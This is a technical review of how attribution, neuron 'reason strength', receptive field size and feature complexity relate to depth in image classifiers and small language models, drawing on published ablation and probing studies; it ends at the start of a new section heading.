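The accuracy of attribution also depends on the network's depth. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) first trained each network further on images with a missing patch, to make such images less unusual for it. They then divided each image into 16 patches, deleted them one at a time and ranked them by how much the correct class's logit fell. They scored how well this ranking matched the attribution method's ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement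 and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

Integrated gradients scored only 0.196 with a black baseline and 0.255 with a baseline of random values on ResNet-50, the network that Melander and colleagues studied. For most of the methods tested, scores fell with depth, from ResNet-18 through ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to ResNet-152. Scores were also lower on deeper versions of VGG than on shallower ones. The test deleted one patch at a time, so it may underrate methods that assign importance to patches that can replace one another.

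The result from Hesse and colleagues suggests that contributions should be least reliable in early layers, which have the most computation after them, although their study compared whole networks and attributed scores to the image rather than to hidden layers. In the last block of ResNet-50, only linear steps remain before the logits, so a channel's contribution exactly equals the effect of resetting it to its black-image activations, while in earlier blocks it only approximates that effect. Some of the apparent change with depth, including the greater success of ablations in later blocks, could therefore come from contributions becoming more accurate.

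Shrikumar and colleagues found a small piece of direct evidence in their network for handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of units whose activations had changed most from the black image, and compared the actual change in the score with the sum of the contributions. The average error was 79% larger in the first convolutional layer than in the second. The comparison between layers is rough, because larger changes in the score can also produce larger errors.

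## How strongly single neurons count as reasons for a class

A contribution measures how much a unit adds to a score, not whether the unit's activation is good evidence for the answer. To measure this, *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) treats a neuron as a reason for or against a statement, such as "the image shows a 3", and calculates how strong that reason is. A neuron here is a single unit, not a whole channel.

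The measure of strength comes from a theory of human belief. Black clouds are a strong reason to expect rain, and a weather forecast may be another. Leitgeb gives such reasons numerical strengths in *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* (2026). These strengths determine how much a rational person should change the odds they assign to a statement, and they can add up or cancel, somewhat like forces on an object.

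### Turning activations into a reason

To apply the theory to a neuron, we run a sample of inputs through the network and list the neuron's activation for each one. This list is the neuron's reasons vector, x = (x_1, ..., x_n). We also need a prior belief b, which assigns each input w_k a probability of being the actual one. The neuron then shifts probability towards the inputs that activate it most. If A is the set of inputs for which the statement is true, its updated probability is

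(b * x)(A) = Σ_(k in A) e^(x_k) b(w_k) / Σ_(all k) e^(x_k) b(w_k)

The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability that A is false. The strength of the neuron as a reason for A is half the logarithm of the ratio of the updated odds to the prior odds:

D = ½ log(updated odds of A / prior odds of A)

Suppose there are four equally likely inputs and the class is true of the first two, so the prior odds are 1. A neuron with activations (2, 2, 0, 0) multiplies the weight of the first two inputs by e², which raises the odds to about 7.4 and the probability of the class from 50% to 88%. Its strength is ½ log e² = 1. A neuron with activations (2, 0, 2, 0) multiplies the weight of one input in the class and one outside it by the same factor, so the odds stay at 1 and the strength is 0. Activations of (0, 0, 2, 2) give a strength of −1, which makes the neuron a reason against the class.

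The strength also equals half the logarithm of a simpler ratio, the average of e^x over the inputs in the class divided by its average over the other inputs. It therefore depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling the activations from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 0, 0) doubles the strength, although in a ReLU network halving the neuron's outgoing weights would compensate and leave every output unchanged. If a neuron's activations all lie between 0 and 1, its strength cannot exceed 0.5, even if the neuron perfectly separates the class from the other inputs.

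The exponential also gives heavy weight to rare, large activations. A neuron that outputs 10 for one of 100 images of a digit, and 0 for every other image in the sample, has a strength of 2.7 for that digit. A neuron that outputs 2 for all 100 images and 0 for the rest has a strength of only 1, although it detects the digit far more reliably.

The calculation uses activations and labels but not the neuron's outgoing weights, so in Joshi and colleagues' terms it measures an association, not the effect of an intervention. It also describes the neuron's behaviour over the whole sample, so a neuron can be a strong reason for "3" and still be inactive on a particular image of a 3.

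For a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add the reasons vectors and calculate the strength of the sum. This is equivalent to updating on one neuron after another. The joint update can be larger than any of the separate ones, although they describe it as an average. For example, if two neurons both have activations (1, 1, 0, 0), each alone raises the probability of the class in the example from 50% to 73%, and together they raise it to 88%.

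### Strengths in a network for handwritten digits

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the measure on a version of LeNet trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels, a pooling layer, a hidden linear layer of 128 neurons and ten output neurons, and its accuracy was above 99%. The researchers took 1,024 test images with their labels, gave each the same prior probability and calculated how strongly every neuron counted as a reason for each digit.

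For the digit 3, strengths were fairly low in the early layers and larger in the later ones, where some neurons counted for the digit and others against it. In one example from the paper, a neuron had a strength of 2.36 for "3", which multiplies the odds by about 112 and would raise a probability of 10% to about 93%. In the output layer, each digit's own neuron was a strong reason for it, and the other nine were strong reasons against it.

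The researchers repeated the calculation on three networks trained from different random seeds. Different hidden neurons favoured the 3 in each network, but the pattern in the output layer was the same. Using training images instead of test images raised the strengths but did not change the overall findings.

The researchers connect the rise in strength to the usual progression from basic shapes to abstract features. Receptive field size may be a more specific explanation. A unit in the second convolutional layer has a 5×5-pixel field, about 3% of a 28×28 image, and a piece of a stroke that small appears in many digits. Neurons in the hidden linear layer receive input from the whole image. Only a pooling step separates the two layers, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of depth from the effect of a larger field. Differences in activation scale between layers could also account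 for part of the rise.

Even if each early neuron is a weak reason, the layer as a whole must contain the information that the network uses to recognise the digit. A second test looked at whole layers, using principal component analysis to reduce their activations for 4,096 images to two dimensions. This method keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Images of the same digit formed clear clusters in the hidden linear layer but not in the first convolutional layer. t-SNE and UMAP, which can follow curved patterns, found more clusters in the convolutional layer, but these were still messier than those in the linear layer.

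### Interventions on the hidden linear layer

To test whether the strengths predict effects, Hornischer and Leitgeb took images of each digit and changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit, out of 128 in the hidden linear layer. They replaced each neuron's activation a with m − 3a, where m is its mean activation. A change succeeded if the network no longer gave the original digit. The success rate was 100% for every digit except 1.

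The opposite test was harder because the network had to answer with a specific target digit. For images of other digits, the researchers chose the 20 neurons that most strongly favoured the target digit and set each to m − 5a. The network then answered with the target digit in about 60% of cases for every digit except 3, 4 and 9. A random wrong answer would match the target about one time in nine. The strengths therefore help to find neurons that can push the network towards a particular digit.

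| Images tested | The 20 neurons changed | New activation | Success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| show the digit | most strongly against it | m − 3a | any other answer | 100%, except for 1 |
| show another digit | most strongly for the target | m − 5a | the target digit | about 60%, except for 3, 4 and 9 |

These interventions are much stronger than an ablation. If a neuron has a mean of 0 and an activation of −2, the formula m − 3a sets it to 6, which may be far beyond its normal range. In the harder test, the KL divergence between the original and altered answers was around 30. If the network was almost certain of its original answer, this means the altered network gave it a probability of about 10^−13.

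The paper reports no comparison with 20 random neurons. This matters most for the easier test, where any change in the answer counts as a success, because changing 16% of a layer this drastically might often change the answer no matter which neurons were chosen.

Training the network to have stronger reasons made the harder intervention work better. The researchers added a loss that is small when each output neuron strongly favours its own digit. Success rates then ranged from 60% to 80% across all digits, and accuracy stayed at about 99.1%. A different loss pushed each output neuron's activation towards 1 for images of its digit and −1 for all others. It raised the success rate to well above 90% for every digit except 2. Only the first loss made the network more resistant to noise designed to fool it. At the higher of the two reported noise levels, accuracy was 44.6% with this loss and 27.1%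 without it.

All of these interventions changed the last layer before the output. The researchers also tested a small language model that judged film reviews. They again found most of the strength in later layers and intervened only in the last one. Changing ten neurons there turned 97.9% of correct "positive" answers into "negative" and 98.6% of correct "negative" answers into "positive". These results are good evidence that late neurons can cause an answer, but they do not establish that early neurons have no causal effect, because the paper reports no interventions on them.

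### Neurons with zero strength that always matter

The low strengths in early layers cannot make up for the missing interventions. For example, two early neurons, u and v, might pass on the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black. Across the four possible combinations, assumed to be equally likely, their activations are u = (1, 1, 0, 0) and v = (1, 0, 1, 0). If the class is true exactly when u and v agree, meaning there is no edge between the pixels, then it is true of the first and fourth inputs.

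Each neuron is active on one input in the class and one outside it, so each has a strength of 0. Together they determine the class. A small ReLU network can compute it as

y = 1 − ReLU(u − v) − ReLU(v − u)

The two hidden neurons in this formula are the edge filter with weights 1 and −1 and its mirror image.

| Layer | Neuron | Activations on the four inputs | Strength for "u and v agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
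| early | u | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| early | v | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| hidden | ReLU(u − v) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.31 |
| hidden | ReLU(v − u) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.31 |
| output | y | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

The reason strengths grow with depth, as they did in LeNet. Yet flipping either u or v alone changes the answer for all four inputs, so each neuron passes the but-for test in every case. Setting u to zero for all inputs reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A neuron with a low reason strength can therefore still have a causal effect.

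A better formula for single neurons would not solve the problem, because any method that compares one neuron at a time with the class will find no connection for u or v. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) describes the reverse case, in which the answer is "yes" when two inputs differ, as the standard example of information that exists only in a combination. Each input alone provides 0 bits about the answer, but together they provide 1 bit.

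Treating the two neurons as a group helps only a little. Their vectors add up to (2, 1, 1, 0), which has a strength of 0.22 and raises the probability of the class from 50% to 61%, even though the pair fully determines the class. If v used 1 for black and 0 for white, it would carry the same information, but the sum would be (1, 2, 0, 1). Its strength would be −0.22, so the pair would count against the class. Adding the vectors is only one way to combine the neurons, and later layers can combine them in other ways.

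The measure can also err in the opposite direction. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, but it can still have any strength.

### Association and effect in trained networks

Few real features will fit the agreement example exactly, so experiments are needed to show how often low strengths mislead. The class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues measured is closely related to reason strength. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tested it in ResNet-50 by removing channels from one large group of layers at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle groups, while removing the most selective channels first did more in the last group. Class selectivity was therefore a useful guide to a channel's importance for overall accuracy only near the output.

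Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared association and effect more directly in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network represents each image patch by a set of activations called a token. They trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. They also copied tokens from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

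In the middle layers, probes could not reliably read the number of shapes in an image from the token of a patch that contained a shape. But when the researchers copied such a token from an image with two shapes into the same position in an image with one, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Both images had the same shape at that position, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer.

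The same general pattern held in 20 pairs of images, though with three or four shapes the copied tokens often moved the answer only part of the way. The probes were linear and were applied to one token at a time, so they could have missed information that was encoded nonlinearly or spread over several tokens. Reason strength has a similar limitation because it measures neurons one at a time or as a simple sum.

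Some features can be read from a network's early layers before they affect its output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Probes read this best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Inserting the same change in activations past the network's midpoint recovered most of the effect, which began near layer 36. The set of texts was small, so these layer numbers are rough. A control feature in the same model showed no such delay, so features in one network can start to affect the output at different depths.

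## Changing the size of the receptive field

Reason strengths, contributions and the effects of ablations all change from layer to layer, but in an ordinary CNN the receptive field changes too. Each layer adds a step of computation and usually widens the field. A trend across layers therefore cannot show whether late features matter more because they result from more computation or because they cover more of the image.

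Researchers can separate the effects of receptive field size and depth by changing the field while keeping the number of layers fixed. For example, ten 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1 have a receptive field 21 pixels wide. Dilation can widen it by spreading each kernel's weights apart. With a dilation of 2, a 3×3 kernel spans 5×5 pixels but uses only nine of them.

| Change to the ten layers | New field (pixels) | Side effect |
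|---|---|---|
| Replace five of the 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels | 11 | fewer weights |
| Use a dilation of 2 in every layer | 41 | each kernel skips pixels |
| Use a stride of 2 in the first layer | 39 | a coarser grid in every layer |
| Enlarge the image to twice its width and height | 21, but half as much of the scene in each direction | more positions to compute |

Each change has a side effect that could itself alter the results, so these experiments need controls.

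### Classifying photographs from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) keeps most of the design of ResNet-50 but replaces many of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which combine the channels at a single position. The resulting BagNets are about as deep as ResNet-50, but the units in their last convolutional layer have receptive fields only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in photographs 224 pixels wide.

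A BagNet computes 2,048 activations for each patch of the image, and a linear classifier turns them into evidence for each class. The logit for a class is the average of this evidence over all N patches:

y = (e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_N) / N

Setting the evidence e_p of one patch to zero lowers the logit by exactly e_p/N, whatever the other patches contain. A patch's contribution therefore equals the effect of removing it, which was not true in the two-out-of-three network. The drawback is that a BagNet's output does not depend on how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five separate wheels would produce more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

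The patches with the most evidence are often easy to interpret. BagNets recognise the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold up their catch. Patches can also explain errors. One BagNet mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because pieces of green cucumber had edges like those of an apple.

With 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the image, the network's top five answers included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, each about 2.2% of the image, they included it for 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. Most of the accuracy on this task therefore does not require large receptive fields, although a network that has them may still use them.

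Brendel and Bethge tested whether distant parts of an image interact by masking separate patches one at a time and then all together. Without interaction, the separate effects on the logit add up to the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so the BagNet is a better model of VGG-16 than of a deep ResNet.

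The patches that influence a BagNet's output also influence ResNet-50's. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest, which covered about 13% of the image. The average probability of ResNet-50's leading class fell to 0.26. When they instead chose the squares by applying integrated gradients to ResNet-50, it fell only to 0.49. Masking changes the input and measures the effect on the output, so this is causal evidence that ResNet-50 depends on many of the same local features.

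### Scrambling the positions of features

Because a BagNet discards the arrangement of its patches, its accuracy does not show how much the arrangement could help. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested this directly. They built five networks with the same number of layers but different kernel sizes, which gave the last convolutional layer fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels. (They call these effective receptive fields, but the numbers refer to the full theoretical fields.)

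They trained the networks on ImageNet, on 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and on 75,471 sketches of 125 kinds of object. Accuracy on the animals and the sketches rose with field size and then levelled off, but field size mattered much more for the sketches. Larger kernels also have more weights, so the researchers widened the 11-pixel network until it had as many weights as the 227-pixel one. Its accuracy rose only slightly, and on sketches it remained below that of a normal-width network with a 15-pixel field.

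The researchers then froze each trained network and fed the features from its last convolutional layer into a follow-up network. In one version, the follow-up network had 3×3 kernels and combined features from across the whole image. In another, it had only 1×1 kernels, which added layers without widening the receptive field. In a third, it had 3×3 kernels, but the researchers shuffled the positions of the features in the same way for every image.

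| Follow-up network | Gain on animals and ImageNet | Gain on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 kernels, original positions | fairly small | large if the first network had a small field |
| 1×1 kernels, original positions | slight | slight |
| 3×3 kernels, shuffled positions | none | smaller than with the original positions, and only for fields of 11 and 23 pixels |

The network with 1×1 kernels added layers without widening the receptive field. It was hardly more accurate than the original network, so extra layers alone do not explain the large gain on sketches. A wide field alone does not explain it either, because the follow-up network with shuffled features also covered the whole image but gained less than when neighbouring features kept their original arrangement. A fixed shuffle loses no information, but it moves related features apart, so small kernels cannot easily combine them.

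Farahat and colleagues also trained follow-up networks on features in their original positions and shuffled the features only during testing. Accuracy fell a little for the animals, more for ImageNet and most for the sketches, and the drop was largest when the first network had a small receptive field. Accuracy fell much less when features were swapped only between neighbouring positions. Because shuffling is an intervention on a trained network, these results show that the follow-up networks relied on the arrangement of the features, especially for sketches.

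The effect of the shuffle also varied between classes within ImageNet. For each class, the researchers divided the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, after the shuffle by the score before it. With 11-pixel features, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across the ImageNet classes that the network had recognised reliably, but only from 0.61 to 0.96 across the animals. Zebras and brain coral, which have distinctive textures, were among the least affected, and water towers and horse carts among the most. A patch of stripes may be a strong reason for "zebra" by itself, but a short line in a drawing fits many objects and becomes a strong reason only in combination with others.

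The useful combinations were still fairly local. Even for sketches, increasing the field beyond 47 pixels, or about 4% of the image, had little effect. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks used features of intermediate size, not the overall shape of an object. They also cropped images repeatedly until the networks could no longer classify them, and found that networks with large fields could still classify smaller crops. However, they enlarged each crop to full size before testing it, so an 11-pixel field covered less and less of the object, which may explain part of the difference.

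### When the field is larger than the image

Resizing the image leaves the architecture unchanged. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, and on enlarged copies. Accuracy was 84.64% at the original size, 92.79% at 224 pixels and 86.77% at 1,024. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so the differences must come from how well the image size suits the network.

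To locate the differences, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the class from each layer's activations. At 32 pixels, probe accuracy rose through the first two thirds of the network and then stopped improving. At 1,024 pixels, it hardly rose in the first half. When they placed the original pictures on a black canvas 160 pixels wide, the pattern resembled the one for 32-pixel images. The size of the object therefore seems to matter more than the size of the image around it.

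Richter and colleagues could predict where probe accuracy would stop improving in networks without skip connections. They define the border layer as the first layer whose input comes from units with receptive fields larger than the image. In VGG-16, the seventh convolution has a receptive field of 40 pixels, so for a 32-pixel image the border layer is the eighth convolution. Probe accuracy barely improved from that layer on. The rule also held for a VGG-19 with dilated kernels, in which the border layer comes earlier, and for a ResNet-18 without skip connections.

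Skip connections complicate the rule because they carry information from small receptive fields past many layers. Richter and colleagues ignored these paths when they calculated the border layer, and found that probe accuracy kept rising well beyond it. *Should You Go Deeper?* instead calculates the border layer from the path with the smallest receptive field, and this version predicts where ResNets stop improving.

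The same paper describes two changes to the architecture. The first replaces the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier. When the shortened networks were trained, accuracy improved in every architecture tested. The second removes two early downsampling steps from ResNet-34, which makes its receptive fields about four times smaller but keeps its convolutions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.76% to 92.21%. The size of the field can thus make a large difference at a fixed depth, although the second change also gave the network a finer grid and required more computation.

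These results come mainly from small images. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) points out that the architectures were not designed for such low resolutions, so the unproductive layers are not necessarily design flaws.

### Why a flat probe curve does not mean no effect

A probe predicts the class from a layer's activations without changing the network or using the layers that follow, so its accuracy does not measure a causal effect. In VGG-16, probe accuracy stops rising after the border, but every layer there is complete and still has a decisive effect on the output. Setting all the activations of one of these layers to zero would make the network give the same output for every image.

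The shortened networks do not contradict this, because they learned to do without the late layers, whereas the original network still depends on them.

The late layers also continue to transform the activations. Richter and colleagues trained a separate probe at each position of several VGG-16 layers. At the border layer, a probe at any of the four central positions classified images about as well as the whole network, while probes at the outer positions did worse. In later layers, the outer probes caught up. The network averages all positions before it classifies the image, so this change probably affects its answers.

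### Early access to the whole image

By comparison, the attention layers of a vision transformer can combine patches from anywhere in the image, so the theoretical receptive field can cover the whole image after a single block. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, reports that some attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) already draw on most of the image in the lowest layers, while others remain local.

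The effective field still changes with depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the field is larger in a transformer's lower layers than in a ResNet's, and becomes much more global about midway through the transformer. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) finds that a patch's features still depend mainly on that patch and only slightly on the others. A transformer thus removes the hard limit on the receptive field of early units, but its early features still tend to be more local.

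*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) examined how spatial information develops in ViT-B/16, a transformer trained only to classify images. The network represents each of an image's 196 patches with 768 activations. Sanghavi trained linear probes to predict whether a patch contained an object boundary and how far away the patch's contents were. The probes read the activations before the first block (layer 0) and after each of the 12 blocks.

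Boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5, and the average error in distance was lowest at layer 8. Sanghavi interprets this as a progression from local structure to the layout of the whole scene. But the error in distance was 0.875 metres at both layers, so the evidence that distance is best read later than boundaries is weak.

In an ablation, Sanghavi removed from each patch's activations h the direction w that the distance probe used, where w has length 1:

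h' = h − (h · w) w

This increased the probe's error at every layer, by between 49% and 165%. Removing random directions changed the error by less than 1% at most of the layers listed, but increased it by about 9% at layer 0 and 2% at layer 6.

| Layer | Original error (metres) | Without the probe's direction | Without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.127 | 2.850 | 1.228 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 2.291 | 0.874 |
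| 6 | 0.878 | 1.305 | 0.892 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.601 | 0.874 |
| 12 | 0.992 | 2.331 | 0.992 |

Much of this result follows from arithmetic. A linear probe multiplies the activations by its weights and adds a constant. Removing its only direction makes the product zero, so the probe predicts the same distance for every patch, and its error must be large unless the constant happens to be a good guess. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, so removing it barely changes the prediction. Sanghavi acknowledges that the ablation shows an effect on the probe, not on classification, and that a full causal test would have to measure the logits.

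A second experiment did run the later layers on altered activations. For 20 pairs of images with very different distances, Sanghavi copied the component along the probe's direction from one image to the other. After a change at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained in the distance predictions at the next layer and 18% at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, 12% remained at the next layer and less than 1% at layer 12. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance in each layer, but the effect could also shrink because the probes in different layers use different directions. The experiment did not measure whether the network's predicted class changed.

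### Which layer should hold which feature

Theory can separate field size from depth more cleanly because researchers can design the task. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, in which each class generates a group of high-level features, each of these generates a group of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Each class or feature can generate any of m interchangeable groups, called synonyms, much as a face can have eyes and a mouth of various shapes.

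To solve the task, a network can learn to treat synonyms alike. The researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed, compared with the difference between two unrelated inputs. In trained CNNs, layers from l + 1 onwards were insensitive to swaps at level l. The theory therefore predicts which layer should first represent a feature regardless of its form.

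The extra layer is necessary even when the field is large enough. Suppose the pairs ab and cd both stand for X, while ad and cb both stand for Y. A first-layer unit that covers both symbols adds one number for the first symbol and another for the second, so the totals for ab and cd have the same sum as the totals for ad and cb. If the two X pairs have equal totals and the two Y pairs do too, all four totals must be equal, so the unit cannot separate X from Y, even with a ReLU.

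*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that two layers can solve the problem. The first layer has a separate unit for each pair, and the second gives equal weights to the units whose pairs mean the same thing. The first-layer units have large enough receptive fields, but they respond to particular forms of a feature rather than to the feature itself. In this case, depth matters independently of the receptive field.

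The model also helps explain when early features can be weak reasons. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep CNNs needed about n_c × m^L training examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. With eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels of pairs, they needed about 4,000 examples out of nearly 17 million possible inputs. The correlation between small groups of input features and the class also becomes detectable above the noise at about this number of examples.

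When the researchers removed these correlations, deep CNNs did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The agreement example, in which neither u nor v is informative alone, is the smallest case of such a task. The solution is hard to learn when many such features must be combined. The early features that networks learn may therefore be weak reasons more often than they are no reasons at all.

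Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks efficiently from inputs and labels alone. Each layer learns a stand-in for the rules of its own level, which the next layer can use. The proof trains the layers one at a time and assumes that the kernels are the same size as the groups, so it does not cover the usual way of training a CNN on photographs.

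Matching the architecture to the data also affects how quickly a network learns. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the last symbol of sequences generated by the same model. CNNs improved faster with additional data than transformers did, because their local, shared filters fit the way the sequences were built. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) shows mathematically that very wide CNNs can also adapt to the spatial scale of a task that depends only on local patterns.

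Photographs are less orderly than these artificial tasks. Objects vary in size, parts overlap, and a patch of fur can look the same on several kinds of animal. The prediction that a feature becomes independent of its form one layer after its parts come together is therefore useful for deciding what to look for in a trained CNN, but it can't be used to calculate the exact layer where this happens.

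## Early features that drive the output

In the artificial tasks, a network needs several layers to recognise a feature regardless of its form. But a network trained on photographs may not rely most on the features that take the most layers to compute. Morcos and colleagues found that removing early channels did more damage than removing late ones, and a study of 10,000 features in ResNet-50 found that simple features contribute more to the output, on average, than complex ones.

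### Measuring how complex a feature is

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and took all their features from its penultimate layer, just before the class weights. A feature here is a direction in the layer's activations, not a single channel. The layer has 2,048 channels, and the researchers looked for 10,000 directions, ten per class, whose weighted sums approximately reproduce the layer's activations:

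f(x) ≈ zD

Here f(x) holds the activations for image x, each row of D is one direction, and z_i is the value of feature i. Neither the directions nor the values can be negative, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. With the rebuilt activations, the network gave its original answer for more than 99% of images.

To measure a feature's complexity, the researchers trained linear probes to predict its final value from the activations of each earlier layer. The accuracy of a probe is R², the share of the feature's variation across images that the probe predicts. If the feature has a variance of 1, its complexity over n layers is

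K = 1 − (R²_1 + ... + R²_n) / n

Suppose a network has four layers. A colour feature with R² values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 has a complexity of 0.1. A whisker feature with values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 has a complexity of 0.65.

The simple features included sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, while the complex ones included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. The complexity measure depends on linear probes, so a feature that an early layer encodes nonlinearly will seem more complex than it is.

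### Simple features contribute more on average

Only a linear step separates the penultimate layer from the logits, so each feature's contribution to a logit is its value times a fixed weight, and equals the effect of removing the feature. Fel and colleagues define a feature's importance as the average size of this contribution, ignoring its sign:

importance of feature i = average of |∂y/∂z_i × z_i|

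After the first pass through the training data, a feature's importance had no clear relationship with its complexity. After 90 passes, simpler features were generally more important. All the features compared were the same number of layers from the output, so differences in depth cannot explain this result.

A feature's average importance also depends on how often the feature occurs. Suppose a grass feature has a value of 4 in a quarter of all photographs and adds 0.5 to the logit per unit. Its importance is 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5. A whisker feature that has a value of 4 in 1% of photographs and adds 1 per unit has an importance of 0.04. Yet in a photograph with both, the whiskers add 4 to the logit and the grass adds 2. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that frequency affects importance. They also describe animal features, which tend to be complex, as more predictive than features such as grass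 and waves, so the general trend has exceptions.

The measure uses only one logit and does not compare classes, so a feature can be important in this sense without being a reason for the network's answer.

Complex features still matter as a group. When the researchers removed features progressively, starting with the most complex, performance declined noticeably. They suggest that many complex features have little importance individually but a substantial combined effect. Simple features were also more redundant, in that more of their information survived when the researchers masked part of the layer. Removing one channel at a time may therefore underestimate the importance of simple features especially.

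The most important features also became simpler during training. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features after each pass through the data. The average complexity of the whole set rose quickly and then levelled off, but that of the most important 1% fell. The researchers compare this to sedimentation, in which important features settle into earlier layers. But they extracted each set independently, so the same features may have moved to earlier layers, or simpler features may have replaced complex ones among the most important. They also say their assumption about linear probes clearly fails early in training, which makes the earliest results hard to interpret.

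### How a simple feature can bypass later layers

ResNet-50's skip connections give an early feature a short route to the classifier. Suppose an early block produces an activation of 3 wherever the image contains blue sky and 0 elsewhere. If the next block's convolutions output 0 for that channel, the sum is still 3, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The same can happen in every later block, after which the network averages the channel over all positions. If sky fills half the image, the average is 1.5, and a weight of 2 for "airliner" adds 3 to that class's logit. The blocks in between can also change the feature. An output of 2 would raise the activation to 5, and an output of −3 would reduce it to 0.

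Fel and colleagues looked for this route by comparing the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations in each block. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images. After the third block, the activations on the skip connections already held nearly all the information about the simple features. Information about the complex features built up block by block, through both the skip connections and the convolutions. CKA measures only an association, and the researchers did not cut the skip connections to test whether simple features need them.

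*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) provides some causal evidence that information can bypass a block. Removing a single layer from a trained residual network, but keeping its skip connection, did not noticeably affect performance. The paper treats such a network as a collection of paths. Each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks has two routes, giving 2^16 = 65,536 paths, which pass through the convolutions of eight blocks on average.

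A feature cannot always stay in the same channel, though. Where the number of channels changes, the skip connection contains a convolution of its own. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied what happens to individual channels in a smaller network of the same family. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly activated the block's input and another that strongly activated the output of its convolutions. The ratio of the channel's responses to these two images, measured after the addition, shows which feature survives:

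mix ratio = response to the input's preferred image / response to the convolutions' preferred image

A ratio well above 1 means that the old feature mostly passes through, and a ratio well below 1 means that a new one overwrites it. In the blocks that halve the resolution, most channels overwrote their input, and in the last block all of them did. In several other blocks, many channels passed their input through. These channels had smaller convolution weights, as in the example where the convolutions output 0.

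A simple feature therefore probably does not pass through the whole network unchanged in one channel. It can still persist as a combination of other channels, which CKA would detect but the mix ratio would not.

### Where a feature is readable and where it is used

As with the language model's representation of expertise, a feature can be readable well before the network uses it. The network may also use the same feature several times. Suppose an early activation h = 2 signals blue. A skip connection carries it to the classifier, while a later block uses it to compute a sky feature, s = ReLU(h − 1) = 1. The logit is

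y = h + 3s = 2 + 3 = 5

Setting h to zero before the later block also removes s, so the logit falls from 5 to 0. This drop measures the total effect of blue. Setting h to zero just before the classifier leaves s in place, so the logit falls only to 3, which measures only blue's direct effect on the classifier.

The importance scores of Fel and colleagues are direct effects in this sense. The score for blue includes the effect of the blue that reaches the penultimate layer, but not the effect blue has through other features computed from it. An early feature's total effect can therefore be larger than its score, or smaller if later features that depend on it move the logit in the opposite direction.

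### Removing colour, texture and shape from the image

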